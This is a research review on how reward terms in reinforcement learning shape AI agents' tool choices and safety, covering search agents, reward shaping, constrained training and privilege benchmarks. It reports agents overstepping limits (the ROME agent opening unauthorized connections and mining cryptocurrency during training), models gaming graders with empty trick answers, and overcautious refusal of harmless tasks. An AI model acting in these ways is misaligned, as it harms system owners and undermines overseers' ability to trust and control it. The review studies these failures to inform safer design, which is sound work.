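Training can also change how safely an agent uses a tool that is normally harmless. Search is the best-studied example, but the effect of training is harder to isolate because having a search tool already makes models less cautious. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that models with access to retrieved documents refused harmful or biased requests less often, even without further training. On some tests, they refused less often than models whose tendency to refuse had been suppressed. In *SafeSearch* (2025), the share of harmful answers from one 8-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 1.9% to 11.2% when it ran as a search agent. Fine-tuning models only to give useful answers raised their share of harmful answers further.

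To measure the effect of training, researchers therefore have to give the model the same search tool before and after training. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* does this with Qwen and Llama models. Under ordinary conditions, training hardly affected refusals. Another language model rated, from 0 to 100, how firmly the models refused harmful requests, and Qwen averaged 91.8 before training and 92.5 after. But in a test condition designed to expose hidden weaknesses, the trained models' searches scored up to 68.6% lower on safety than the original models' for Qwen and 69.6% lower for Llama. The trained models often made several harmful searches in a row.

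The experiment rewarded the model for answers that exactly matched the correct one and for output in a format that alternated between reasoning, searching and answering. The researchers blame the first reward, because a query that closely repeats the question tends to find the answer, and a model that has learned to write such queries will also closely repeat a harmful request. The format reward is a shaping term that encourages searching, so it may also have contributed, but the researchers did not train a model without it.

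The researchers also added a penalty for queries that the model represented internally in a similar way to harmful ones. With this penalty, the trained models searched about as safely as the original models. An equivalent penalty based on a random direction in the model's internal representations had no such effect. This is good evidence that a single term in the reward can change how safely an agent uses a tool. But the penalty was designed to prevent harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a bonus or an efficiency penalty would cause it. The models also had only one tool, so the experiment could not test whether they would choose a more dangerous one.

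### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The most striking report of harm is in *Let It Flow* (2025), in which a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba describes building ROME, an agent for programming and other work on computers. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the servers where the agent was training, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

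The team at first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across different runs, and they coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself. In one case it opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer, and in others it used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. None of the prompts included instructions to do any of this, and none of the tasks required it.

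Unlike the agents in the simulations, ROME did real harm. It diverted computing power, raised costs and weakened the security of a working network. The team describes the events as "instrumental side effects" of using tools freely under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" implies that the actions served a further goal, such as completing the task or gaining resources, but the paper does not identify one. It includes no comparison with an agent that had the same tools but no reinforcement learning, and it does not give the number of episodes affected.

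The reward described elsewhere in the paper makes a connection with shaping look unlikely. ROME earned a positive reward only if its finished work passed every test, and steps earned less credit the more tool calls separated them from the end. Mining does not help a program pass its tests, and any extra calls it takes would reduce the credit for earlier steps. The account of the incident does not specify the reward used in those runs, but mining would not have increased the agent's reward under the published one.

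The agent may instead have been repeating something from the code it had learned from, or trying commands more or less at random. Mining could then persist for a while if it happened to occur in attempts that succeeded for other reasons, since training credits every step of a successful attempt. The paper does not test any of these possibilities.

The Axios headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* overstates the evidence, since nothing in the paper shows that the agent wanted to be free. ROME is good evidence that an agent can misuse its tools during training, but not that a reward for speed, cost or progress led it to do so.

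### How to isolate a shaping term

A small experiment could settle the question. Researchers could give a single model tasks that either of two tools can complete, as in ToolPrivBench. One tool would sometimes cause damage, which a hidden performance function would record. They would then train several copies of the model on rewards that differ in only one term. For example, one copy might receive only the outcome reward, and another the same reward minus a penalty for each step.

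A third copy of the agent could receive a potential-based shaping term, which gives feedback along the way without changing which tool is best. If only the copy with the step penalty learned to prefer the dangerous tool, the extra feedback alone could not explain that preference.

In an experiment, the dangerous tool should be faster in some tasks and slower in others. An agent that has learned to prefer speed will then choose it only where it is faster. If the dangerous tool is always faster, as in most toy examples, researchers cannot tell a preference for speed from a preference for power, or from a habit the model already had. They would also need to measure the model's choices before training, because the rates in ToolPrivBench vary widely between models.

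Varying the size of the step penalty would make the test more convincing. Suppose the reward in the brush and sweeper example now subtracts 1 for every breakage. The sweeper breaks something in 10% of uses and saves four steps, so the agent should prefer the brush if the penalty per step is below 0.025 and the sweeper if it is above. If the agents switched tools close to that value, it would be hard to attribute the switch to anything but the step penalty. The researchers would have to avoid dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group, since that can move the switching point.

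The tests should include temporary failures and unfamiliar tools, to see whether the preference carries over to new situations. They should also include emergencies in which the dangerous tool is the right one, because otherwise an agent that never uses it would look perfectly safe.

About 200 test episodes for each version of the reward would usually be enough to distinguish a harmful choice rate of 10% from one of 20%. But all the episodes from one trained agent are affected by the same random variation in its training, so the researchers would need several training runs for each version.

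They could also remove the charge once the agent prefers the sweeper, then continue training. If the agent went back to the brush, that would be strong evidence that the charge had been sustaining the preference. If it stuck with the sweeper, the charge might still have caused the preference, because an agent that rarely tries the brush has little chance to learn that the brush is now just as good.

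## Changing the reward to prevent harmful choices

A designer can often stop an agent from making needless tool calls by changing one term of the reward. In a 2026 experiment, a single penalty removed almost all of them. There is much less evidence that changing the reward leads an agent to choose a safe tool over a dangerous one, mainly because researchers have tested most of these changes on search tools, calculators and image tools.

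### Paying for tools only when the answer is right

A bonus for every call rewards an agent even if it then fails the task, so an obvious repair is to pay the bonus only when the final answer is correct. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, did this for a model that reads two long answers to a question and picks the better one. The model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical papers before it decides. Its reward is

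$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{answer}} > 0]\;\lambda\,R_{\text{tool}},$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one, $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 for choosing the right tool, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A right decision therefore earns 1.5 with the right search and 1 without it, while a wrong decision earns nothing, however well the model searched.

When Hu and colleagues removed the condition, the model searched excessively in training and in later tests. They show this in a graph but don't report the number of extra searches. When they removed the tool reward altogether, the model avoided its tools and judged less accurately. Doubling $\lambda$ made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.

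The condition does not require the tool to have helped. Suppose an agent answers correctly with probability $p_0$ without a tool and $p_1$ with it, and a correct answer that used the tool earns an extra $b$. The agent gains from the call whenever

$$(1+b)\,p_1 > p_0.$$

If $b$ is 0.5 and the agent is right 90% of the time without the tool, calling the tool raises its expected reward even if accuracy falls to 61%. Without the condition, the call would raise expected reward at any accuracy above 40%, so the condition reduces the distortion but leaves much of it. The bonus is also unaffected by any damage that leaves the answer intact.

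In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a bonus of this kind to train a model of the same name, which can zoom in on parts of a picture. They gave the bonus for correct answers that involved at least one zoom, and expected this condition to discourage unnecessary zooming. The model's score on V\*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, rose from 71.2% to 90.1%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later audited DeepEyes in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* and found that it used its tool on more than 94% of questions but scored lower on V\* with the tool than without it. When they replaced its first close-up with a random part of the picture that did not contain the object in question, its answers still described the object as visible in 98.8% of cases. When they repeated the training, the rate of such false descriptions rose from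 51.7% to 100%, while accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%.

Zhao and colleagues blame the training questions, many of which the model could answer without zooming. They trained their own model on questions where the right close-up improved its answers, and rewarded it for answering without the tool when it could do so reliably. It judged correctly whether the object was in the close-up 94.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for DeepEyes. The bonus could still be a cause, though, because DeepEyes could collect it for a close-up it ignored on questions that needed no zoom.

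Other designers have added limits. The bonus in *LexiHorizon* (2026) depends on the quality of the answer and stops growing after 30 calls, so a correct answer still receives a larger reward with 30 searches than with three. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) combines a conditional bonus with penalties, because an agent might otherwise rotate a picture that is already upright or keep cropping one after finding the answer. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* rewards tool use in the first stage of training and only correct answers in the second. The second stage removes the incentive to make empty calls, but an agent may keep the habit if nothing penalizes it.

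### Searching because of an irrelevant cue

An agent can also learn bad tool habits from a reward with no bonus. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter helps. They rewarded only correct answers. In each training run they attached an irrelevant cue, such as a tag that looked like a web index entry, to every factual question. Then they attached the same cue to mathematics problems and counted how often the model searched the web.

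| Cue | Test problems | Search rate without the cue | Search rate with the cue | With the cue, after training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.9% | 40.1% | 0.2% |
| Web-index tag | DeepMath (harder problems) | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 0.1% |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Instruction on answer format | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
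| Instruction on answer format | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% |

The web-index tag raised the search rate by up to 39.2 percentage points. The reward did not penalize these searches as long as the answer was right. But some cues coincided with worse answers. Accuracy on GSM8K was 81.6% with the instruction on answer format and 93.4% without it.

The model formed this habit of needless tool use only with a tool it had learned to use well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. When Yang and colleagues attached programming cues to the mathematics problems instead, the model did not learn to run Python needlessly on factual questions. The cue also had to suit the tool, since programming cues attached to factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points.

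The effect also depended on how often the cue accompanied factual questions. For the format instruction, the effect on DeepMath was 21.7 points when the cue always accompanied them, 11.7 points at 80% of the time, and zero at 70%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

If urgent requests in training usually needed an administrator's tool, an agent might learn in the same way to use one whenever a request contains the word "urgent". This is speculation, since the unnecessary searches in this experiment caused no harm.

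### A penalty for unnecessary calls

Yang and colleagues then added a penalty. A second model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary, and every unnecessary one reduced the reward by 0.5:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{task}} - 0.5 \times (\text{calls judged unnecessary}).$$

A correct answer receives a reward of 0.5 if the agent made one needless search, and no reward if it made two. After this training, the cues raised the search rate by at most 0.3 points. Accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed about the same or improved. On GSM8K with the web-index tag, for example, it was 92.8%, compared with 83.0% without the penalty.

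In reward shaping, what each term measures matters more than the number of terms. Here, the outcome-only reward allowed the bad habit and an extra term removed it, which counts against the argument in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that each extra component gives a model something new to exploit. The chemistry agent that Dariani and colleagues trained also stopped making surplus calls once its reward took them into account. Training became less stable when they also rewarded the model for reproducing each tool's numerical results exactly. Only 57% of the numbers in its answers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1%, so the extra term often lowered the reward for answers that were essentially right.

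Each condition was run only once, for 30 updates. The published results for the penalty also cover only mathematics problems, which never require searching, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether would have done just as well on them.

The definition of "necessary" is a bigger problem for safety. The judge's instructions count a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool, and they explicitly count double-checking as unnecessary. In the shared-folder example, the judge would probably penalize the backup. Under the rule for efficiency penalties, an agent facing a penalty of 0.5 makes the backup only if skipping it would ruin more than half of its attempts, but the actual risk was 1 in 200.

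This definition also doesn't help an agent choose between two tools. Since the brush and the sweeper can each clean the floor, neither is strictly necessary. A judge that followed its instructions would penalize both equally, and the sweeper would keep its advantage of 0.20. The same problem applies to ToolPrivBench, where any of six tools could complete the task. The designer would have to ask the judge whether a less dangerous tool would have been enough.

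*ARCHER* (2026) compares the agent's tool calls with a reference solution instead of using a judge. If the reference solution uses no calculator, an agent that calls one loses 0.2, whether it makes one call or ten. Because the reference is fixed, the agent cannot gain reward by persuading a judge, but it also loses reward for any sensible precaution that the author of the reference left out.

### Can the judge be gamed?

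A model that learns from a judge's verdicts may learn to fool the judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this with judges that check answers to mathematics problems. Some of these judges accept responses that contain no answer, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". In 12 of 36 training runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model came to rely on such a response.

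That proportion overstates how often this would happen naturally. The untrained model produced responses of this kind only 19 times in 174,760, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its earlier training data. In three runs without the planted responses, the model never exploited the judge.

The runs give a useful rule for predicting which trick a model will learn first. A model can learn a trick only if it tries the trick and the judge accepts it, so Lyu and colleagues multiplied the rate of attempts by the rate of acceptance. If 4% of the 256 responses in each update use a trick and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the trick earns a reward about six times per update. In all 12 runs, the trick with the highest product took hold first, while the trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

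A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9%) was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the other (93.3%) in one of three. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where honest successes are rare and an accepted trick therefore earns more reward than most other responses in its group. Blocking the successful trick with a fixed rule delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 updates before the model adopted another trick. But one judge, xVerify, accepted trick responses on no more than 0.4% of problems and was never exploited, so a judge can be robust at least to known tricks.

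These judges graded answers rather than tool calls. The necessity judge in *Spurious Tool Use* reads what the agent sends to the tool, so an agent could add a comment claiming that the call is essential. The agent in that paper had little reason to do so, because it could avoid the penalty by not searching. It would have more reason if the call saved time, as using the sweeper does. No one seems to have tested this. A designer could start by measuring how often the untrained agent makes such claims and how often the judge accepts them.

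### Setting a limit on harm

Constrained training leaves the reward for the task alone and sets a separate limit on harm. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ the expected amount of harm and $d$ the limit, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

The usual method turns the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training. It looks for a solution to

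$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

This expression is called the Lagrangian, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of harm. After each batch of attempts, the training program raises $\lambda$ if the agent did more harm than the limit allows and lowers it if the agent did less. The designer has to decide how much harm is acceptable, but doesn't have to choose the penalty for each breakage.

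With the original brush and sweeper, a limit of 0.02 damaging events per task lets the robot use the sweeper in up to 20% of tasks, because the sweeper breaks something in 10% of uses. The sweeper earns 0.20 more than the brush per use, so the robot maximizes its reward by using it that often, for an average of 0.69 per task. Subtracting the average damage of 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 per task leaves 0.59, which is less than the 0.65 it would get by always using the brush. The limit cuts the damage by 80% compared with always using the sweeper, but the robot still chooses the harmful tool in one task out of five.

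The adjustable penalty settles at 2, the value that a fixed penalty had to exceed to make the robot switch to the brush. At exactly 2, the robot has no preference between the two tools. In practice, the penalty can swing above and below 2 as the robot switches between them, so the robot may keep to the limit only on average. An average also doesn't show who bears the damage, since the robot could use the sweeper every time in one office and never in the other four.

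The method counts only detected harm. If the designer detects half the breakages, the limit allows the robot to use the sweeper in 40% of tasks. If the designer detects only one in ten, the sweeper appears to cause 0.01 damaging events per use, and the robot can use it every time.

A fixed limit can also be too strict. In the blocked hospital corridor, where the sweeper was the better tool, the robot could still use it in only a fifth of emergencies. A limit of zero would suit the office but not the corridor, so the designer would need a different limit for each. However, a penalty equal to the actual harm a breakage does can work in both. The limit applies only to the policy that training is meant to reach, so the robot may still break things during training, which is a good reason to begin in a simulator.

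### Penalizing side effects in general

Every method described so far requires someone to define the harm. To avoid listing every kind of damage, Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing a robot's impact on the environment in general. Researchers have since proposed several ways to measure impact.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. It penalizes an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing:

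$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max\bigl(A(b,s) - A(x,s),\;0\bigr).$$

Here $S$ is the set of possible states, $x$ is the current state and $b$ is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. $A(x,s)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $s$. Breaking a vase is penalized even if the designer never mentioned vases, because it puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. If those states make up half of all states and were easy to reach before, the penalty is 0.5. Moving a chair adds little or nothing to the penalty, because the agent can move it back.

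Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, asks how an action affects the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. For $n$ such goals, it penalizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|,$$

where $Q_i$ is the return that the agent could get if it pursued goal $i$ from then on, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Because the formula uses absolute values, it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. That could discourage an agent from calling a tool that gives it lasting administrator access.

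Both penalties depend heavily on the comparison with doing nothing. In one of Krakovna's examples, a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so after collecting the reward the robot can reduce its measured impact by putting the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, rather than with having done nothing from the start, removes this incentive. Comparing with the starting state instead may lead the robot to interfere with changes that people make. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* addressed this interference by counting only future tasks that would have remained possible under a default policy.

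The formulas also seemed impractical for large environments such as an office, where nobody can list every possible state. In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli reported some progress in larger simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. They found that preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects while the agent still did its task.

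These worlds are very different from a company's servers, where the formulas could miss important harms. For example, an agent that sends private records to the wrong person does serious damage but hardly changes what it can do next. The formulas would also penalize an agent for permanently deleting a folder at its owner's request, because the deletion is irreversible. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, also caution that penalties on impact may have some of the same problems as reward shaping.

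### Rewarding the safer of several attempts

Another approach is to have a language model compare whole attempts and to reward the safer ones. Agarwal and colleagues used this in MOSAIC, the method that taught three models to write down safety checks. The model being trained makes four attempts at each task, and the judge model compares every pair. An attempt gets 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie, so its score for safety and suitability lies between 0 and 3. Correct formatting earns up to 2 more points, and long turns incur the length penalty. A turn of 1,600 tokens loses 3 points, the most an attempt can gain from the comparisons.

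Comparing attempts in pairs lets the judge consider when an agent stops. An agent that refuses a malicious instruction at once and one that follows it halfway may reach the same outcome, and a judge scoring them separately can give them similar scores. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with separate scores, its harm score was 0.14 and it refused 79% of harmful tasks. With pairwise comparisons, its harm score was 0.09 and it refused 87%.

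The same composite reward had different effects on different models.

| Measure | Qwen2.5, before → after | Phi-4, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score on malicious tasks | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Refusal of malicious tasks | 74% → 87% | 94% → 88% |
| Success of malicious instructions inserted in the prompt | 55% → 42% | 19% → 28% |
| Refusal of harmless tasks | 13% → 15% | 43% → 19% |

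Training made Qwen2.5 safer. Phi-4, which had been refusing almost half of all harmless tasks, became more useful but somewhat less safe. The judge chose the "safer and more appropriate" attempt, and those two aims can conflict when a model is overcautious, so a designer who combines them in one score has to test each separately after training.

These results concern malicious requests and instructions, whereas the cleaning robot's task is harmless and only its tool is dangerous. In ToolPrivBench, learning to refuse harmful requests did not reliably lead models to choose safer tools. A judge could in principle favour attempts that use the less powerful tool, but only if some of the four attempts do so. If all of them take the same needless risk, comparing them does not train the model to avoid it.

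### Penalizing rough movement

Two students in the Stanford course that produced the calculator and code-repair experiments tested direct safety penalties on a simulated robot arm. GPT-4o wrote the original rewards, which did not account for how fragile the objects were. In one task the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a target, and in the other it had to slide an object to a target. As rough measures of safety, the students recorded how often the arm's commands were too strong and how often they changed abruptly.

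GPT-4o's first reward for the sliding task penalized distance to the target and, slightly, strong commands, but gave no bonus for success. The arm succeeded in 14% of attempts. After GPT-4o revised the reward based on training results, the arm succeeded in 64%, and the reward tracked success much more closely. But abrupt changes also rose from 8.8% to 14.3%, so a reward can fit the task better without making the robot gentler.

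The students then added a penalty for rough movement. In separate runs, they instead penalized the arm for departing from a reference policy trained only on task success.

| Task | Training | Success | Excessive commands | Abrupt changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding | Revised reward | 64% | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| Sliding | With movement penalty | 62% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Sliding | With reference policy | 58% | 2.2% | 9.9% |
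| Picking and placing | Revised reward | 52% | 15.5% | 24.4% |
| Picking and placing | With movement penalty | 3% | 59.2% | 0.1% |
| Picking and placing | With reference policy | 93% | 23.3% | 57.5% |

The movement penalty worked well for sliding. In picking and placing, it almost eliminated success, and excessive commands became more common even though the penalty covered them. The students think it suppressed the corrections that an arm needs to grasp and lift an object. Making the penalty ten times stronger reduced success at sliding to zero as well. The reference policy greatly improved picking and placing but made the movements rougher. Strong commands and abrupt changes are only proxies for damage, and the arm had no choice of tools, but the results show that a safety penalty can be useful only within a narrow range.

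### Checking the reward before training

Many errors in a reward can be found before any agent trains on it. Knox and colleagues devised eight checks to find them. A reward that fails any of the first four is flawed, and failing any of the others is a warning. They wrote the checks with self-driving cars in mind, but all eight apply to the cleaning robot.

| Check | A failure in the cleaning example |
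|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A step cost that the designer added only to speed up learning |
| Wrong order of preference | A clean floor with a broken vase earns 0.90 with the sweeper, and a clean floor with an intact vase earns 0.70 with the brush |
| Too much tolerance of risk | The reward favours the sweeper even if every use breaks something |
| A loophole that agents can learn | A bonus that the robot can collect repeatedly |
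| A missing outcome | Breakages |
| An outcome counted twice | One penalty for breaking the vase and another for the cost of replacing it |
| Trial-and-error design | Lowering the breakage penalty until the robot learns faster |
| An incomplete description | No mention of the discount factor, which can favour the sweeper on its own |

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 used reward shaping. Of the eight they examined closely, none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. "Safe" here means that shaping does not harm learning, for example because it leaves the best policy unchanged, not that the car avoids hurting people. One paper penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian or another vehicle behaving unpredictably.

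The check on preferences compares two imagined cases. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison scored the crash higher. Knox's slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* show how this can happen with a reward of 1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that completes four stretches and then crashes earns 3, while the parked car earns 0.

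A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still favor unsafe behavior. In another of Knox's examples, a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50, which is the order people would choose. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten earns an average of 4, so it still scores higher than staying parked. Under each of the nine published rewards, a car that drove no more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old could still score higher by driving than by staying parked.

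The same calculation would help with tools. If the designer of the cleaning robot subtracts 1 for each breakage, the sweeper earns more reward as long as it breaks something in fewer than 20% of uses. If the penalty matched the true harm of 5, the limit would be 4%. A designer who sees the 20% limit can tell that the penalty is too small without training a robot.

If the penalty is large enough, the agent may learn to do nothing, as the parked car does. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty for collisions and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The final reward then reflects the real harm of a collision, but the agent may do more damage early on, so this too is best done in a simulator.

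Knox's general advice to designers is to avoid shaping rewards, and to keep any shaping in a separate function. Designers can then plot both the true return and the shaped return during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true one falls, the agent is probably exploiting the shaping. In the cleaning example, this check works only if the true reward penalizes breakages. Otherwise the sweeper would score well on both.

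Few designers work this way. Knox reports a survey of 24 experts in which 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error, adjusting it until the agent behaved as they wanted. In an experiment, 53% of experts wrote rewards whose best policies did poorly on a harder version of the same small task. A reward tuned in an office without vases could fail in a similar way.

Knox concedes that reward design has no established best practices yet, and neither the paper nor the slides report a test of whether agents trained on rewards that pass the checks do less harm. The checks also depend on which comparisons the designer thinks to make. A designer who never compares a journey that leaks the passenger's address with one that doesn't will not notice that the leak has no effect on the reward.

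## Limiting harm without relying on the reward

A designer who cannot foresee every kind of damage can restrict the agent's tools instead of trying to perfect its reward. For example, a cleaning robot without a motorised sweeper cannot break a vase with one, even if its reward favours that tool. This approach requires knowing what the task needs, which is usually easier than knowing everything that could go wrong. If the agent must keep some powerful tools, training, instructions and labels can make it less likely to use them needlessly. In tests from 2026, all three reduced needless use, but none eliminated it.

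### Removing a tool, requiring approval or teaching restraint

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges they need for the job, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. A privilege is permission to do something on a system, such as reading a file or changing a database. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *least privilege* explicitly covers processes that act on behalf of users, as many AI agents do.

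Removing a tool also prevents the agent from using it when it would be the right choice. With damage counted, the brush was worth 0.30 more per task than the sweeper in the office, but 0.10 less in the blocked hospital corridor. If the robot would otherwise use the sweeper in both places, removing the sweeper is worthwhile as long as fewer than three quarters of the robot's jobs are emergencies.

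Requiring approval keeps the tool available, but a person or a separate program has to agree to each use. A supervisor could refuse the sweeper in the office and allow it in the corridor. However, people who see many routine requests may begin to approve them without reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. If the agent asks to use a harmful tool in 20% of tasks, a supervisor who wrongly approves one in ten of those requests reduces harmful use to 2% of tasks. A supervisor who approves nine in ten reduces it only to 18%.

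Teaching the agent to avoid a tool changes how it chooses tools. The agent can still use the tool when necessary, without supervision, but it may also use it when it shouldn't. Some teaching is useful even with strict limits on which tools the agent can use, because the permitted tools can still do damage. For example, an agent that needs a command for deleting temporary files could run it on the wrong folder.

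### Training agents to prefer weaker tools

Yang and colleagues, who built ToolPrivBench, also trained three small Qwen3 models to choose tools with less authority. They first used 1,994 demonstrations, written by a larger Qwen model, in which an agent compares the tools' permissions and recognises that a temporary error does not make a tool inadequate. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,199 other requests, without showing the models any solutions. They needed the demonstrations, because when they tried reinforcement learning alone on one of the models, its reward fell to almost zero and stayed there.

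The method still shapes the reward, but it uses labels for the tools rather than an estimate of the damage. An attempt scores 1 if the agent completes the task with ordinary tools only, 0.3 if it uses a stronger tool after trying all the ordinary ones, −1 if it uses a stronger tool too early, and 0.1 in other cases, such as giving up. A further adjustment for length and efficiency ranges from −0.6 to +0.1.

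This efficiency adjustment is too small to make a stronger tool the better choice when an ordinary one would work. Success with ordinary tools earns at least 0.4, which is also the most that an agent can earn by turning to a stronger tool later. But giving up can earn as much as 0.2, while using a stronger tool after trying all the others can earn as little as −0.3. An agent could therefore learn to give up when it needs the stronger tool.

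| Model | Over-privileged choices after training | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Tool selection (MetaTool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 39.7% | 78.0 → 77.4 | 95.2 → 93.3 | 79.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.0% | 81.6 → 81.3 | 96.0 → 95.0 | 79.4 → 79.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 18.9% | 80.3 → 79.6 | 95.8 → 95.2 | 67.5 → 65.8 |

Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to less than half that. General ability hardly changed, except that Qwen3-4B lost about three points in tool selection.

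These results may not carry over fully to real work. In both training and testing, each ordinary tool failed the first time and worked the second, so an agent could do well just by learning to retry. The ordinary tools were also always enough, so the tests could not show whether the trained agents would still use a stronger tool when nothing else worked.

Yang and colleagues also tried instructing agents to use the minimum permissions and to retry tools of the same level before moving to a stronger one. The instruction reduced over-privileged choices less than training did, and its effect weakened after tools had failed.

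### Showing agents how powerful each tool is

An agent can follow such an instruction only if it can tell which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, therefore added a label to every tool description, stating whether the tool could read, write or administer and rating its privilege from 1 to 10. They tested eight models on all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios under five conditions: no help, the instruction, the labels, both together, and a control with irrelevant labels.

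In the table, a premature choice means using a stronger tool before trying every ordinary one. Safe completion means finishing the task without using a stronger tool.

| Model | Premature: no help | Premature: labels | Premature: both | Safe completion: no help | Safe completion: labels | Safe completion: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
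| Qwen3-30B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 6.8% | 11.8% | 14.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% | 41.4% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 20.0% |

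The labels alone reduced premature choices most in Qwen3.5-397B, by 19.3 percentage points. The same model had the largest gain in safe completion, from 18.8% to 51.1%, when it received both the labels and the instruction. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone produced more safe completions (68.9% and 30.0%, respectively) than the combination did.

Any extra text in a tool's description might change an agent's choice. To rule this out, the control used labels of the same format that gave each tool's typical response time, which is unrelated to its privilege. These labels did not significantly reduce premature choices in any model, so the improvement must have come from the privilege information itself. In DeepSeek-v3.2, the rate of premature choices rose from 18.6% to 30.7%, probably because the model often ended a scenario without calling a tool when there were no labels,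 and the irrelevant labels made it call tools more often.

Fewer premature choices did not always mean less use of powerful tools. For Qwen3.5-397B, the labels reduced premature choices by 19.3 points, but the share of scenarios in which it tried every ordinary tool and then used a stronger one rose by 15.1 points. For example, when the model had to publish an article without the labels or the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a stronger one. With the labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once before switching. With both, it retried the first tool, which worked.

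The same problem makes it hard to judge whether training is worth the effort. On Qwen3-8B, the instruction alone reduced premature choices to 29.8%, close to the 27.0% that Yang and colleagues reached by training, and adding labels reduced them to 16.2%. The comparison is rough because the model's initial rate differed between the studies. More importantly, even with the instruction and labels, Qwen3-8B still used a stronger tool at some point in 63.4% of scenarios. Yang and colleagues counted only premature choices, so their trained agents may also have just waited longer before using a stronger tool.

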